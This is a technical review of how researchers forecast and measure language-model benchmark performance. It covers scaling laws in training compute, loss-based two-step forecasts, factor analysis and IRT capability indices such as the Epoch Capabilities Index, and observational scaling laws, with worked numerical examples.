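score = g + (1 − g) σ(β log₁₀C + α),

where g is the guessing rate and C is training compute. The slope β is the number of logits that a tenfold increase in compute adds, and α moves the curve left or right.

In an invented example, a model trained with 10^21 FLOP scores 37% on a test with four options per question, and one trained with 10^23 FLOP scores 64%. The developer wants to predict the score at 10^25 FLOP. With g = 0.25, the corrected scores are (0.37 − 0.25)/0.75 = 0.16 and (0.64 − 0.25)/0.75 = 0.52. Their logits are −1.66 and 0.08. The logit rises by 1.74 over two tenfold increases in compute, so β = 0.87, close to the 0.79 that Mertens and colleagues found for MMLU-Pro. The second point then gives α = 0.08 − 0.87 × 23, or about −19.9. At 10^25 FLOP the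 logit is 0.08 + 1.74 = 1.82, so the corrected score is 0.86 and the actual score is 0.25 + 0.75 × 0.86, or about 90%.

A curve with two coefficients always passes through two points, so the fit can't reveal whether the law is wrong. The forecast is also subject to chance. If the test has 500 questions, the 64% has a standard error of about 2 points, and an error of that size moves the forecast by about 2 points. In practice, developers fit the curve to many more than two models, which reduces this problem, but they still have to choose its shape.

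### Going through the loss

Small models often score close to the guessing rate, which leaves almost nothing to fit a curve to. Their loss still improves steadily, and the two-step method relies on this. In *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025) describe several versions of the method before arguing for predicting scores directly from scale.

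The developer begins by training a series of small models. For each benchmark question, the developer records the probability that a model gives to the correct answer, takes the negative logarithm, usually adjusts it for the length of the answer, and averages over the questions. The result is the model's loss on the task, as opposed to its loss on general text. Truong and colleagues, following Bhagia and colleagues (2024), write the two steps as

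L = A/C^β + γ

score = a σ(b(L − L₀)) + c.

The first formula is an ordinary scaling law with a floor γ. The second is an S-curve in which c is the score from random guessing, a is the distance from c to the top of the curve, and L₀ is the loss at the midpoint. The constant b is negative because a lower loss means a higher score. To make a forecast, the developer puts the planned compute into the first formula and the resulting loss into the second.

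Meta's Llama 3 report (2024) used this template for multiple-choice benchmarks, with an adjusted loss on the correct option and an S-curve to convert that loss to accuracy. Bhagia and colleagues gave a systematic recipe based on a "ladder" of small models. Gadre and colleagues (2024) used loss on general text to predict the average over many tasks. They found that the logarithm of the average error rate was nearly linear in the loss, so equal reductions in loss cut the error rate by about the same fraction.

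Both steps introduce errors, and the second can magnify those of the first. Suppose that the S-curve for a four-option test is 0.25 + 0.75σ(−10(L − 0.8)), and that the scaling law predicts a loss of 0.80 for a planned model. The forecast score is then 62.5%. If the loss turns out to be 0.83, the curve gives 56.9%, so an error of 0.03 in the loss shifts the score by 5.6 points. The curve is flatter near the top, where a loss of 0.53 instead of 0.50 lowers the score by only about 1 point. Any error in the S-curve itself adds to this error. The two could cancel, but a developer can't count on that.

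Truong and colleagues note that fitting the S-curve is sensitive to the fitting program's starting values and settings, and that the constants hold for only one combination of model and benchmark. The method also needs a correct answer whose probability it can measure. This is simple for multiple-choice questions, but a programming problem has many correct solutions, and it isn't obvious which loss should stand in for the chance of writing one of them.

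### The advance forecast for GPT-4

OpenAI made the best-known early forecast of this kind, and made it for code. It used HumanEval, a benchmark in which a model writes short Python functions. The pass rate on a problem is the share of a model's attempts that work. OpenAI fitted

−(average of ln pass rate) = αC^(−k)

to models with at most a thousandth of GPT-4's compute, and recorded its predictions before GPT-4 had finished training, using only information from before the run. Very low pass rates are hard to measure, and the logarithm of zero does not exist, so it set aside the 15 hardest problems. It divided the others into six groups by how well smaller models had done on them. The prediction for the third-easiest group was very accurate. Four of the other five came out almost as well, but on the easiest group GPT-4 did worse than predicted.

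OpenAI also accurately predicted GPT-4's final loss on the company's internal code, using models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of the compute. It made the prediction shortly after the run had started and used no partial results.

The HumanEval result is good evidence that direct prediction can work, because extrapolating a thousandfold to a model that is still in training is a much harder test than fitting a curve to finished models. But OpenAI left out the problems where a surprise would have been most likely. It also predicted the average logarithm of the pass rates, while the usual benchmark score averages the pass rates themselves, and a good forecast of one is not necessarily a good forecast of the other. If a model passes one problem 90% of the time and another 10% of the time, its ordinary score is 50%, but the average of the logarithms corresponds to a pass rate of 30%.

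Outsiders could not repeat the exercise. The report includes a graph for only one of the six groups, does not quantify the prediction errors, and omits GPT-4's size and training compute. Predicting scores from scale has the advantage that the forecasts can be checked, but only if someone publishes the compute.

### One step instead of two

Krajewski and colleagues, at Apple, did publish theirs. They trained 130 models with up to 17 billion parameters and 350 billion tokens, on a mixture of web text, code and mathematics, and tested them on twelve benchmarks. For models with 20 tokens per parameter, they propose

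−ln Q = A/C^α,

where Q is the score after the correction for guessing. Each benchmark has its own A and α. The formula resembles OpenAI's, but it takes the logarithm of the average score instead of averaging the logarithms.

Taking logarithms again gives ln(−ln Q) = ln A − α ln C, a straight line in log compute that ordinary least squares can fit. The scores follow an S-curve, which stays near zero for small models and approaches 1 for large ones. When Q is close to 1, −ln Q is almost equal to the error rate 1 − Q, so the error rate falls as a power of compute, as it does under the logistic law. The two laws differ at lower scores. The logistic curve is steepest at a corrected score of 50%, while this one is steepest at 1/e, or about 37%.

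That difference can change the predicted score. In the invented example, −ln Q is 1.83 for the first model and 0.65 for the second, so a hundredfold increase in compute divides it by 2.8. Another hundredfold increase brings it to 0.23, which means a corrected score of 0.79 and an actual score of 84%. The logistic law predicted 90% from the same two points. Neither curve has a derivation. Krajewski and colleagues say they chose theirs because it fits the data.

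They also measured the guessing rate on multiple-choice tests instead of assuming it, by averaging the scores of ten tiny models. The average was 29% on ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions, and 21.5% on the harder ARC-Challenge.

For the main test, they fitted the law to models trained with 3 × 10^18 to 6 × 10^21 FLOP, leaving out those that scored within 5 points of chance, and predicted the scores of models trained with up to 6.7 times more compute. The average error over the twelve benchmarks was 2.0 percentage points. It was smallest on SciQ, another set of science questions, at 0.5 points, and largest on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, at 5.6. A "broken" power law, a more flexible direct formula with six constants and a slope that can change at one point, had an average error of 2.5 points. Each formula did better on six of the twelve benchmarks, so the simple law's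 average error was lower mainly because it avoided some large misses.

Krajewski and colleagues then ran the two-step method on their own models, with either a straight line or an S-curve from loss to accuracy. The average errors on the larger, held-out models were as follows:

| Method | Error in percentage points | Relative error |
|---|---|---|
| Direct, simple power law | 1.5 | 2.0% |
| Direct, broken power law | 2.0 | 2.7% |
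| Two steps, straight line | 4.4 | 6.7% |
| Two steps, S-curve | 4.7 | 6.4% |

They blame compounding errors. The broken power law has about as many constants as the two-step versions and still did much better, which supports their explanation over the possibility that the two-step versions have too many constants. Within the data, most of the measures of loss they tried predicted accuracy with an R² above 0.95, but even a relationship that close can give poor forecasts when the loss that goes into it is itself a forecast.

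The comparison is less general than it appears from the table. It seems to cover only five of the twelve benchmarks in the main test, all multiple-choice (the two ARC sets, SciQ, PIQA and HellaSwag), because its averages for the direct laws exactly match those for these five. That would leave out all the mathematics and code, where the direct law had its largest error.

A factor of 6.7 is also a short extrapolation compared with OpenAI's factor of a thousand. Krajewski and colleagues did try other cutoffs, starting from 6 × 10^19 FLOP, about 600 times less than their largest run. The direct laws stayed fairly stable, while the two-step methods needed much larger training runs before their relative error was consistently below 10%. Every method's forecasts were unreliable below some amount of compute, which differed by benchmark.

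The direct law extends to models with different ratios of tokens to parameters. Krajewski and colleagues replaced A/C^α with A/N^α + B/D^β, the loss formula of Hoffmann and colleagues without the floor. The average error was 1.8 points on held-out runs that were either larger than the rest or had 160 tokens per parameter. It was 1.2 points when predicting the average of ten benchmarks at 20 tokens per parameter. For a developer planning the next model in a series, predicting scores directly from scale looks like the better default, at least when enough of the small models score clearly above chance.

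### Other families and peculiar benchmarks

A direct law gives the same forecast for any two models with the same compute. This is harmless within one series, but it causes errors when someone applies the curve to another developer's models. In *Predicting Task Performance with Context-aware Scaling Laws*, Montgomery, Park and colleagues (2025) fitted a direct law to twelve variants of Llama 2 7B and 13B. Their law predicts the score from compute and prompt length, since a longer prompt can contain more worked examples. For Llama 2 70B, which had over five times as much compute as the 13B model, the predictions were within about 3 points of the actual scores on arithmetic, common-sense questions and translation. On common-sense questions, the prediction was 26 points too low for Google's Gemma 2 2B and 10 points too high for Gemma 2 27B.

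The usual fix is to give each family its own α or its own curve. The law then fits, but it no longer puts the families on a common scale. Each benchmark has a separate curve, so twelve benchmarks give twelve answers about which family uses its compute better, and the law provides no way to combine them. Post-training causes a similar problem because it can change scores considerably with little additional compute. Some forecasters respond by fitting only the upper boundary of the scores. Krajewski and colleagues used only models that had not been post-trained.

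The law also doesn't separate an ability from a peculiarity of the benchmark. GPT-4 scored 92% on GSM8K, but OpenAI had included part of the benchmark's training set in GPT-4's training data. A high score could therefore come from skill at mathematics or from practice on very similar questions. Training data can also matter more to a score than compute. When Krajewski and colleagues trained models on C4, a collection of web text, general knowledge improved with compute much as before, but scores on mathematics and code were at chance level. Compute predicted mathematical progress only for models whose training data contained enough mathematics.

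The upper limit of a benchmark raises the same difficulty. Some questions have wrong or ambiguous answers, so even an excellent model may not reach 100%. Krajewski and colleagues added a constant to their law to allow for this, which reduced the error on HellaSwag, a test of choosing the most sensible continuation of a text, from 3.0 points to 0.8. The estimated maximum was 91%. But GPT-4 had already scored 95.3% on HellaSwag, under somewhat different test conditions, so faulty questions probably don't explain that maximum. On WebQuestions, a set of factual questions, the estimated maximum was 51%, which Krajewski and colleagues consider unlikely to be correct. A curve can flatten because the questions are faulty or because this series of models has stopped improving at the task, and the scores on one benchmark are not enough to tell which.

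## The view that ability should be estimated from scores alone

Scores on many benchmarks can answer questions that scores on one cannot. For example, if models all stall at 91% on one benchmark but keep improving on thirty others, the problem is probably with that benchmark's questions, whereas if they stall on every benchmark, the models have probably stopped improving. Some researchers therefore estimate ability from the whole pattern of scores, as psychologists do with people, and leave compute out of the calculation.

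A practical reason for this view is that the developers of many leading models keep their training compute secret. Gringras and Salahshoor (2026), in *Frontier Lag*, cite a fall from 58 to 40 in the average score on the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which rates developers on how much they publish about their models. Outsiders can usually still test a model whose compute is secret, or at least read its reported scores.

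Another argument is that, to be fair, a measure of ability should depend only on what a model can do, not on what went into it. If the estimate used compute, two models with identical scores would get different ability estimates whenever their training compute differed, and an unusually efficient model would be rated lower for having used less. Training compute also cannot distinguish between some test-takers. The index in *A four axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* includes human baselines, which have no training compute, and treats each thinking-effort setting of a model as a separate test-taker, although all the settings share the same training.

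Finally, leaving compute out avoids circular reasoning. If an analyst estimates abilities by assuming that they rise with log compute, and then plots them against log compute, the plot will slope upwards partly because of the assumption. An estimate based only on scores could turn out to be unrelated to compute, so finding a relationship is evidence that compute matters.

### What factor analysis finds

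According to Kearns, *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities* (Burnell, Hao and colleagues, 2023) was the first factor analysis of language models' abilities. It applied exploratory factor analysis to the scores of 29 models on 27 tasks from HELM, a public collection of tests. In this method, the analyst chooses only the number of factors. Every factor can load on every task, and the analyst then interprets each factor from the tasks with the highest loadings.

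Using a rule that balances fit against simplicity, Burnell and colleagues found three factors, which they interpreted as comprehension, language modeling (predicting the next token) and reasoning. Together the factors explained 82% of the variance in scores. Correlations between the factors ranged from 0.22 to 0.51.

The model nevertheless fitted poorly. Two common indices, CFI and TLI, compare a factor model with one in which the tasks are unrelated. Analysts usually want both to be at least 0.95, but here they were 0.70 and 0.61. A third index, RMSEA, measures the remaining misfit and should be at most about 0.08, but was 0.26. Burnell and colleagues blame the small sample, which is plausible, since they estimated 81 loadings from 29 models. A Bayesian method that works better with small samples produced similar groups of tasks. This is some reassurance about the choice of method, although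 both analyses used the same 29 models.

The reasoning factor looks especially fragile. Two versions of OpenAI's InstructGPT davinci model scored 3.1 and 3.6 on it, and no other model scored above 1.04. Much of the correlation among the reasoning tasks could therefore come from these two models.

Still, an analysis without compute can reveal how abilities differ. Log parameter count correlated at 0.70 with comprehension, but only at 0.51 with reasoning and 0.49 with language modeling. Instruction tuning, which trains a model to follow requests, correlated with better reasoning (0.44) and worse language modeling (−0.50). A curve that predicts an average score from compute would hide these differences, and it would have been hard to fit because 10 of the 29 models had no known token count.

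Ilić and Gignac (2023), in *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*, used a much larger sample. They started with 3,862 models from the Open LLM Leaderboard and removed near-duplicates, leaving 591. Scores on their twelve tests had an average correlation of 0.73 with one another, compared with 0.45 to 0.50 for tests of human abilities.

Ilić and Gignac planned a confirmatory factor analysis, in which the analyst specifies in advance which tests each factor affects and sets all other loadings to zero. This is a stricter test than exploratory analysis because the specified pattern may not reproduce the correlations. Their pattern, which they took from a theory of human intelligence, had four abilities (fluid reasoning, quantitative knowledge, domain knowledge, and reading and writing), all of which depended on a general ability.

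The planned model failed because its best fit required negative variances for two of the four abilities, which is impossible. Ilić and Gignac then turned to exploratory analysis, but neither a one-factor nor a two-factor model fitted well enough. They settled on a bifactor model, which has a general factor that loads on all twelve tests and a narrower one that loads only on the tests of knowledge and reading. They also let the errors of three pairs of similar tests correlate. This model fitted well on most indices, with a CFI of 0.984, and its general factor explained 65.6% of the variance.

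The good fit is weaker evidence than a good fit of the originally planned model would have been, because Ilić and Gignac chose the structure after seeing the data. The choice of tests probably also strengthened the general factor. Nine of the twelve tests came from a single benchmark, MMLU, and the three composites of domain knowledge correlated at 0.98 or 0.99. They acknowledge that their tests were narrower than a full set of human intelligence tests, but point out that verbal tests for humans correlate at only 0.55 to 0.60.

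They then compared the general factor with parameter count, which they had not used to estimate it, and found a correlation of 0.54. They report that parameter count explains about 25% of the variance in general ability, although squaring 0.54 gives 29%. Ability rose steeply up to about 10 billion parameters and more slowly after that, so a linear correlation understates the relationship. Even so, a large part of the general factor seems to have other causes, which would count against the claim that it is only a proxy for size.

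A more recent sample had an even stronger general factor. Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh (2026), in *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities*, analysed 156 models on ten widely used benchmarks. They chose the number of factors by parallel analysis, which keeps only factors stronger than those found in random data of the same size. Only one factor met this criterion. It explained 75% of the variance and had a loading above 0.76 on every benchmark. Haznitrama and colleagues see this result partly as a flaw in the benchmarks, many of which seem to measure the same thing.

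But Maimon, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *From Benchmarks to Skills*, found eight factors among 60 models and 44 tasks. They used more varied tasks, chose the number of factors with the aim of covering 85% of the variance, and required the factors to be uncorrelated. Analysts often rotate such factors to make them easier to interpret, which can spread a general factor's variance over several narrower ones. Maimon and colleagues do not claim that eight is the one correct number. The positive correlations between benchmarks are robust across these studies, but the number of abilities depends a good deal on the tasks and the analyst's rules.

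### Putting different benchmarks on one scale

Factor analysis works best when nearly every model has taken nearly every test. That is rarely possible over several years, because benchmarks become too easy and developers replace them. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) wanted to compare models despite the missing scores. They had 1,324 scores for 179 models and 38 benchmarks, so about four fifths of the possible combinations were missing.

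Their solution is a two-parameter IRT model that treats a whole benchmark as if it were one question:

score = σ(α_b(C_m − D_b)).

C_m is the capability of model m, D_b is the difficulty of benchmark b, and α_b is the benchmark's slope, which corresponds to the discrimination of a question. A program searches for the capabilities, difficulties and slopes that minimise the squared errors over all the scores, plus a small penalty on extreme values.

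Two models can be compared even if they weren't tested on all the same benchmarks. Suppose an old model was tested on an easy benchmark and a medium one, and a new model on the medium one and a hard one. Their scores on the medium benchmark show how far apart the models are, which also lets us place the easy and hard benchmarks on the same scale. If the models shared only one benchmark, any peculiarity of that test could distort the comparison, so Ho and colleagues dropped models with fewer than four scores.

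The scores alone do not determine the capabilities, difficulties and slopes. As in any IRT model, the zero point is arbitrary. The unit is arbitrary too, because doubling all the capabilities and difficulties while halving the slopes changes no prediction. For example, a capability of 1.5, a difficulty of 1 and a slope of 2 give a predicted score of σ(2 × 0.5), or 73%, and so do a capability of 3, a difficulty of 2 and a slope of 1. Ho and colleagues fix the scale using WinoGrande, a benchmark in which a model chooses between two ways of completing a sentence. They set its difficulty to 0, which fixes the zero point, and its slope to 1, which fixes the unit.

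This makes predictions for WinoGrande easy to work out. The original GPT-4 has an estimated capability of 1.60, so its predicted score is σ(1.60) = 1/(1 + e^−1.60), or 83%. For GPT-5, at 2.65, the predicted score is 93%. The formula has no guessing level, so it predicts 27% for a model with a capability of −1, even though random guessing gets about 50% on WinoGrande.

Although the formula contains neither dates nor compute, capability at the frontier rose roughly linearly over time, by about 0.55 units a year, which is about the distance from GPT-4.5 to GPT-5. The best-fitting line with one bend had a slope of 0.35 units a year before April 2024 and 0.69 afterwards. This is weak evidence of a real acceleration, because the same procedure detected an acceleration in 38% of simulated datasets that had none.

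The linear trend also depends on the S-curve. Ho and colleagues replaced the S-curve with a straight line cut off at 0% and 100%, which predicted left-out scores about as well. Near the top and bottom of a benchmark, the two convert the same difference in score into different gaps in ability, so the data do not fully determine how large a unit of progress is.

To give the units a more concrete meaning, Ho and colleagues related them to task time horizons, a measure from the evaluation group METR. A model's time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, that it can complete at a given rate of success. They fitted a line from capability to the logarithm of the horizon on about 60% of the models that had both measures and used the rest for validation. The R² was 0.85, and the resulting formula, in minutes, is

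time horizon = exp(3.69C − 4.58).

This gives a time horizon of about 4 minutes for GPT-4 and 3 hours for GPT-5. At 0.55 units a year, the horizon doubles about every four months. Single benchmarks mostly predicted the horizon less well, with a median R² of 0.62 over the 18 that had enough data, so combining them seems to help. But the combined score and the time horizon both rose quickly over the same period, and any two measures that did so would correlate strongly.

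The formula's errors also show strengths and weaknesses that a single capability number leaves out. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better than predicted on SWE-Bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs, and Gemini 2.0 Flash did worse. On GeoBench, which involves images, Gemini models did better than predicted and several Claude models did worse. Ho and colleagues treat this as weak evidence that Anthropic optimises its models more for code and Google DeepMind more for images. They also cite an analysis by Burnham, who used nearly the same data and found a second component that he called "Claudiness", a combination of strong coding with weak vision and mathematics.

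### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Epoch AI uses the same formula for its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which it updates as new models come out, but it has since changed how it estimates the numbers. Epoch AI's *Methodology* describes a Bayesian fit, which produces a range of plausible capabilities for each model as well as an average. The size of the errors can vary between benchmarks, and the errors shrink as the expected score approaches 0% or 100%. Epoch AI now fixes the scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 130 and GPT-5 to 150, instead of using WinoGrande.

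The interpretation of these values depends heavily on the slopes. ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles, and WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning tasks, both have a difficulty of 145.4, but their slopes are 0.21 and 0.08. A model with an ECI of 150 should therefore score σ(0.21 × 4.6), or 72%, on ARC-AGI and σ(0.08 × 4.6), or 59%, on WeirdML. A model with an ECI of 140 should instead score lower on ARC-AGI, at about 25%, than on WeirdML, at about 39%.

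According to Epoch AI's *Included benchmarks*, the index now covers 264 models and 59 benchmarks. Epoch AI corrects the scores for guessing before the fit, and also corrects for known errors in the questions. For example, the older version of FrontierMath had errors in about 40% of its problems, so Epoch AI rescaled its scores. Using known errors to set a benchmark's upper limit is better than estimating the limit from where the scores of one series of models level off.

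Other researchers can use the index without knowing anything about a model's training. Gringras and Salahshoor used it to check how up to date academic evaluations of language models were. In 12,668 papers, the median gap between the models tested and the best one publicly available at the time was 10.45 points, about half the distance from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to GPT-5. If they had compared models by compute instead, they would have had to guess how much many of the best models used.

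The index also allows the non-circular test of whether compute matters. In the Rosetta Stone paper, Ho and colleagues fitted

C_m = k ln F_m + b,

where F_m is the training compute of model m and b captures the quality of the training methods. They estimated k within three families of Llama models, where the methods were the same, and got an average of 0.168. Ten times the compute therefore adds 0.168 × 2.30 = 0.39 units of capability, or about eight months of progress at the frontier. The slope could have been zero, since no compute figures had gone into the capabilities.

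When they used all models with known compute instead, k rose to 0.22. They consider this estimate biased upwards, because newer models tend to use both more compute and better methods, and the regression attributes part of the methods' effect to compute. Estimates within families avoid this bias, but each of the three families had only four models, and k ranged from 0.12 to 0.20.

### Is leaving out compute neutral?

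Epoch AI says that it makes no assumptions about how capability relates to compute. This is correct in one sense, because compute does not appear in the formula. But a statistical model that leaves out compute still has to treat small and large language models in some way, and how it treats them is also an assumption.

The index assumes that each benchmark works in the same way for every model. It gives a benchmark one slope and one difficulty, but Ho and colleagues apply it to models some of which have around 4,000 times as much training compute as others. A mathematics benchmark might mostly separate small models by whether they understand the questions, and large ones by whether they can reason through several steps. A single slope would then be an average that describes neither group well.

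Psychologists test this kind of assumption by checking whether equally able people from different groups do equally well on a question. Zhu (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence*, applied a similar test to a capability scale for 782 models, also estimated from scores alone. The scale uses ten "anchor" benchmarks to connect older and newer models. On six of the nine anchors that the test could assess, models rated equally able performed differently depending on when they were released. Zhu regards this as consistent with test questions leaking into the training data. However, newer models are usually trained with more compute, which might also contribute to the differences.

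Removing the six benchmarks hardly changed the ranking of the models (its correlation with the original ranking was 0.998), but it did change the distances between them. Zhu used the scale to measure how fast the price of a given level of capability was falling. Under two of three ways of handling measurement error, the part of the fall due to better models shrank to about half. A scale based only on scores may therefore rank models reliably and still give the wrong rate of progress. Ho and colleagues got similar growth rates, mostly between 0.43 and 0.64 units a year, when they dropped benchmarks at random, but random removal is unlikely to take out all the suspect benchmarks at once.

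The results also depend on which models are in the sample, because of range restriction. Suppose that two benchmarks were related only through compute, and that compute explained 32% of the variance in each, as it does on MMLU-Pro. Their correlation would be 0.32, but only about 0.05 among models whose compute varied tenfold. The 65.6% and 75% of variance that general factors explain therefore partly reflect the range of models sampled.

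The ECI also starts with a flat distribution over capability. Before any scores are included, it therefore treats a model trained with 10^22 FLOP and one trained with 10^26 FLOP as equally likely to have any given capability, which hardly anyone believes. This makes little difference for a model with twenty informative scores, because they outweigh any reasonable starting distribution. For a model with only four, training compute could noticeably narrow the range of plausible capabilities, but the index does not use it.

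Many measurement models start by assuming that ability follows a bell curve around the average, which pulls uncertain estimates towards the middle. Leaving out compute can then bias the comparison it was meant to protect. In the PISA calculation without background information, this pull reduced a measured ability of 1.0 to 0.80. If language-model scores were equally precise and a large increase in compute raised ability by 1 unit, the estimates would rise by only 0.8 on average. Zhu found a similar problem when imputing capability from scores alone, without using price, which reduced the estimated effect of capability on price to 61% of its value.

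PISA uses family background to prevent the same bias in comparisons between groups. The flat distribution in the ECI avoids this bias but makes the estimates noisier. Including compute need not be circular if its weight is estimated from the data and can be zero. The reasoning becomes circular if someone then presents the correlation between the resulting ability estimates and compute as new evidence.

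## The view that benchmark scores can stand in for compute

Training compute is a good measure of scale within one model family, but not across families. Meta's OPT 66B and its later Llama 2 7B used similar amounts, 7.1 × 10^22 and 8.4 × 10^22 FLOP, yet scored 27% and 44% on MMLU, a test of general knowledge. Compute is also secret for many proprietary models. Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024), in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, therefore replace compute with abilities calculated from ordinary benchmark scores. They call the result an observational scaling law because it comes from observing existing models.

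Ruan and colleagues hypothesize that all language models share the same few abilities, and that families differ only in how efficiently they turn compute into those abilities. Two models with equal abilities should then do equally well on a new task, even if one needed ten times as much compute to reach them. If this is right, researchers can fit one curve to dozens of families, which would help a lot because a family usually has only three to five sizes. When Ruan and colleagues fitted compute laws to single families, Qwen1.5 and OPT, each law accurately forecast performance on one of two tasks but not the other.

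### From compute to abilities to scores

The hypothesis has three parts. Let S be the list of a model's abilities, C its training compute and f its family. Then

benchmark score i ≈ γᵢ · S

S ≈ θ_f log C + ν_f

logit(target score) ≈ β · S + α.

The dot stands for a weighted sum. The first line gives the scores on ordinary benchmarks, with weights γᵢ that are the same for every model. The second line gives the abilities of the models in one family, where θ_f is the amount each ability gains when log C rises by 1 and ν_f sets the starting level. The last line gives the score on the target task, which the researcher wants to predict. Only the second line has the subscript f, so families can differ only in that line.

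Substituting the expression for S into the last line gives

logit(target score) ≈ (β · θ_f) log C + (β · ν_f + α).

Within one family, both bracketed terms are constant, so this is the ordinary logistic law in log compute. The slope and the starting level differ between families, but β and α do not. For example, with only one ability and β = 4, a family whose ability rises by 0.5 with each tenfold increase in compute gains 2 logits on the target task per tenfold increase, and a family whose ability rises by 0.25 gains 1.

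### Principal component analysis

Ruan and colleagues calculate the abilities with principal component analysis (PCA). PCA finds the weighted sum of benchmark scores that varies most across models, with the squared weights adding up to 1. This sum is the first principal component. The second is the sum that varies most among those uncorrelated with the first, and so on until there are as many components as benchmarks.

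Suppose four models score 23, 45, 61 and 71 on a mathematics test and 36, 40, 52 and 72 on a reading test. Both averages are 50. The first component turns out to be

0.8 × (mathematics − 50) + 0.6 × (reading − 50),

which is −30, −10, 10 and 30 for the four models. The second has weights of −0.6 and 0.8, and its values are 5, −5, −5 and 5. The squares of the first set add up to 2,000 and those of the second to 100, so the first component accounts for 2,000/2,100, or 95%, of the variance. An analyst who keeps only the first would reconstruct the last model's scores as 50 + 0.8 × 30 = 74 and 50 + 0.6 × 30 = 68, fairly close to the real 71 and 72. Adding the second component reproduces them exactly.

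### Three components from eight benchmarks

The data covered 77 base models (models without instruction tuning) from 21 families, with training compute from 1.3 × 10^20 to 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP. The eight benchmarks were MMLU, ARC-Challenge, HellaSwag, WinoGrande, GSM8K, HumanEval, TruthfulQA and XWinograd (a multilingual test). Kearns counts seven, perhaps because Ruan and colleagues dropped GSM8K whenever the target task was arithmetic or GSM8K itself.

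Three components account for about 97% of the variance in these scores, and the first alone for nearly 80%. All eight weights in the first are positive, from 0.08 for TruthfulQA to 0.55 for GSM8K, so Ruan and colleagues read it as general capability. The second contrasts mathematics and code with common-sense tests such as HellaSwag, and they call it reasoning. They call the third programming. It mostly reflects HumanEval, whose weight of 0.83 accounts for 69% of the squared weights.

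The 97% is a share of the total variance in raw scores, because Ruan and colleagues did not rescale the benchmarks to have equal spread. Most of that variance comes from benchmarks on which the models' scores differ widely. TruthfulQA, where the base models all score between 32% and 60%, contributes little.

Within model families, the first component rises almost linearly with log compute. In the twelve families that Ruan and colleagues plot, R² is at least 0.94. Several families have only three or four models, and a straight line fits so few points easily, but Pythia and OPT have eight each and still reach 0.99 and 0.98. MMLU alone is much less regular, with an average R² of 0.71 within families, because small models all score near chance. Other benchmarks become too easy for large models. Combining benchmarks gives a measure that remains informative over about five orders of magnitude of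 compute.

The slopes run from 0.13 per tenfold increase in compute for OPT to 0.58 for CodeLlama. Ruan and colleagues interpret the slope as a family's efficiency, but part of this difference probably comes from the benchmarks. Every OPT model scores near chance on MMLU, so a component that gives MMLU a large weight can't rise much in that family. The linear relationship also can't continue indefinitely, because scores cannot exceed 100%.

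The other two components track compute less closely. The second rises with compute in Pythia, falls in Llama 2 and stays flat in Falcon. In 2026, *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* likewise reported that, on the Open LLM Leaderboard, the best values of the first component rose clearly with compute while those of the second and third were almost flat. These results are consistent with the equations, which allow a slope of zero, but they mean that only the first component is a natural substitute for compute.

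### Forecasting stronger models from weaker ones

For the main test, Ruan and colleagues extracted the components and fitted the target law using only the 47 models with no more compute than Llama 2 7B. They then predicted the scores of the other 30. For comparison, they fitted a logistic law in compute to the same 47 models.

Four of the target tasks came from a 2022 paper by Wei and colleagues, who called them "emergent" because small models failed at them and larger ones suddenly succeeded. Ruan and colleagues argue that a steep S-curve looks like a jump when it is plotted from only about five models. Models near the cutoff had already mastered arithmetic, so Ruan and colleagues lowered the cutoff for the two arithmetic tasks to a quarter of the usual compute.

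Three more forecasts were for GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. The models answered directly, wrote out their reasoning first (chain-of-thought prompting), or did that five times and gave the most common answer (self-consistency). The table gives typical errors in percentage points, which are the square roots of the published mean squared errors.

| Target task | Compute | Three components | Three components, later models added |
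|---|---|---|---|
| Unscrambling words | 11 | 5 | 6 |
| Questions in Persian | 10 | 4 | 6 |
| Three-digit subtraction | 27 | 13 | 11 |
| Two-digit multiplication | 33 | 11 | 10 |
| GSM8K, direct answer | 6 | 3 | 5 |
| GSM8K, chain of thought | 19 | 7 | 8 |
| GSM8K, self-consistency | 19 | 7 | 8 |

The last column comes from a test that few papers in this field attempt. Ruan and colleagues published their fitted formulas in May 2024 and promised to test them on future models. By September they had 20 new models from eight families, including Llama 3.1 405B. The errors in the last column appear to cover the old and new test models together. They rose most for direct answers to GSM8K, which Ruan and colleagues concede were "a bit off", but remained well below those of the compute law. The formulas therefore capture more than the peculiarities of the models available in May.

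The comparison with compute is still not quite fair. To predict how Llama 3.1 405B will do at multiplication, the compute law uses only its training compute, whereas the observational law uses its scores on ordinary benchmarks, which don't exist until the model has been trained. The observational law extrapolates from weak models to strong ones, but it predicts one score from other scores. Ruan and colleagues accept that their law cannot guide pretraining decisions as a compute law can. It is more useful for predicting how a new benchmark or prompting technique will work on models that are too strong or too expensive to have been included in the fit.

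Compute was the better predictor in a few cases. With the usual cutoff, its error on three-digit subtraction was about 5 points, against 18 for the components. On BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of difficult tasks, its error with chain-of-thought prompting was 6 points, against 10 for the components. Ruan and colleagues suggest that averaging over BIG-Bench Hard's many tasks cancels much of the noise that usually makes the compute law less accurate.

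The number of components also affects the error. For three-digit subtraction, the error was about 60 points with one or two components, far worse than with compute. It was 13 points with three components and 22 with four. Ruan and colleagues chose three partly because it worked best in most of their experiments, so the choice partly depended on results from the test models. The last column deserves more weight in part because the models released later played no role in that choice.

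The method does not need all 47 weaker models. When 12 were chosen by a rule from experimental design that picks families covering the range of abilities well, the errors on the three GSM8K tasks were about 3, 11 and 11 points, compared with 4, 23 and 24 when 12 were chosen at random.

### Agents and prompting

Observational laws are most distinctive for proprietary models, for which no compute law is available. Ruan and colleagues used them on AgentBench and AgentBoard, two collections of multi-step tasks such as operating a website. They held out the top tenth of models on each benchmark. The typical prediction error was 1.5 points on AgentBench, where the held-out models included GPT-4 and Claude 2, and 6 points on AgentBoard, where GPT-4 was held out.

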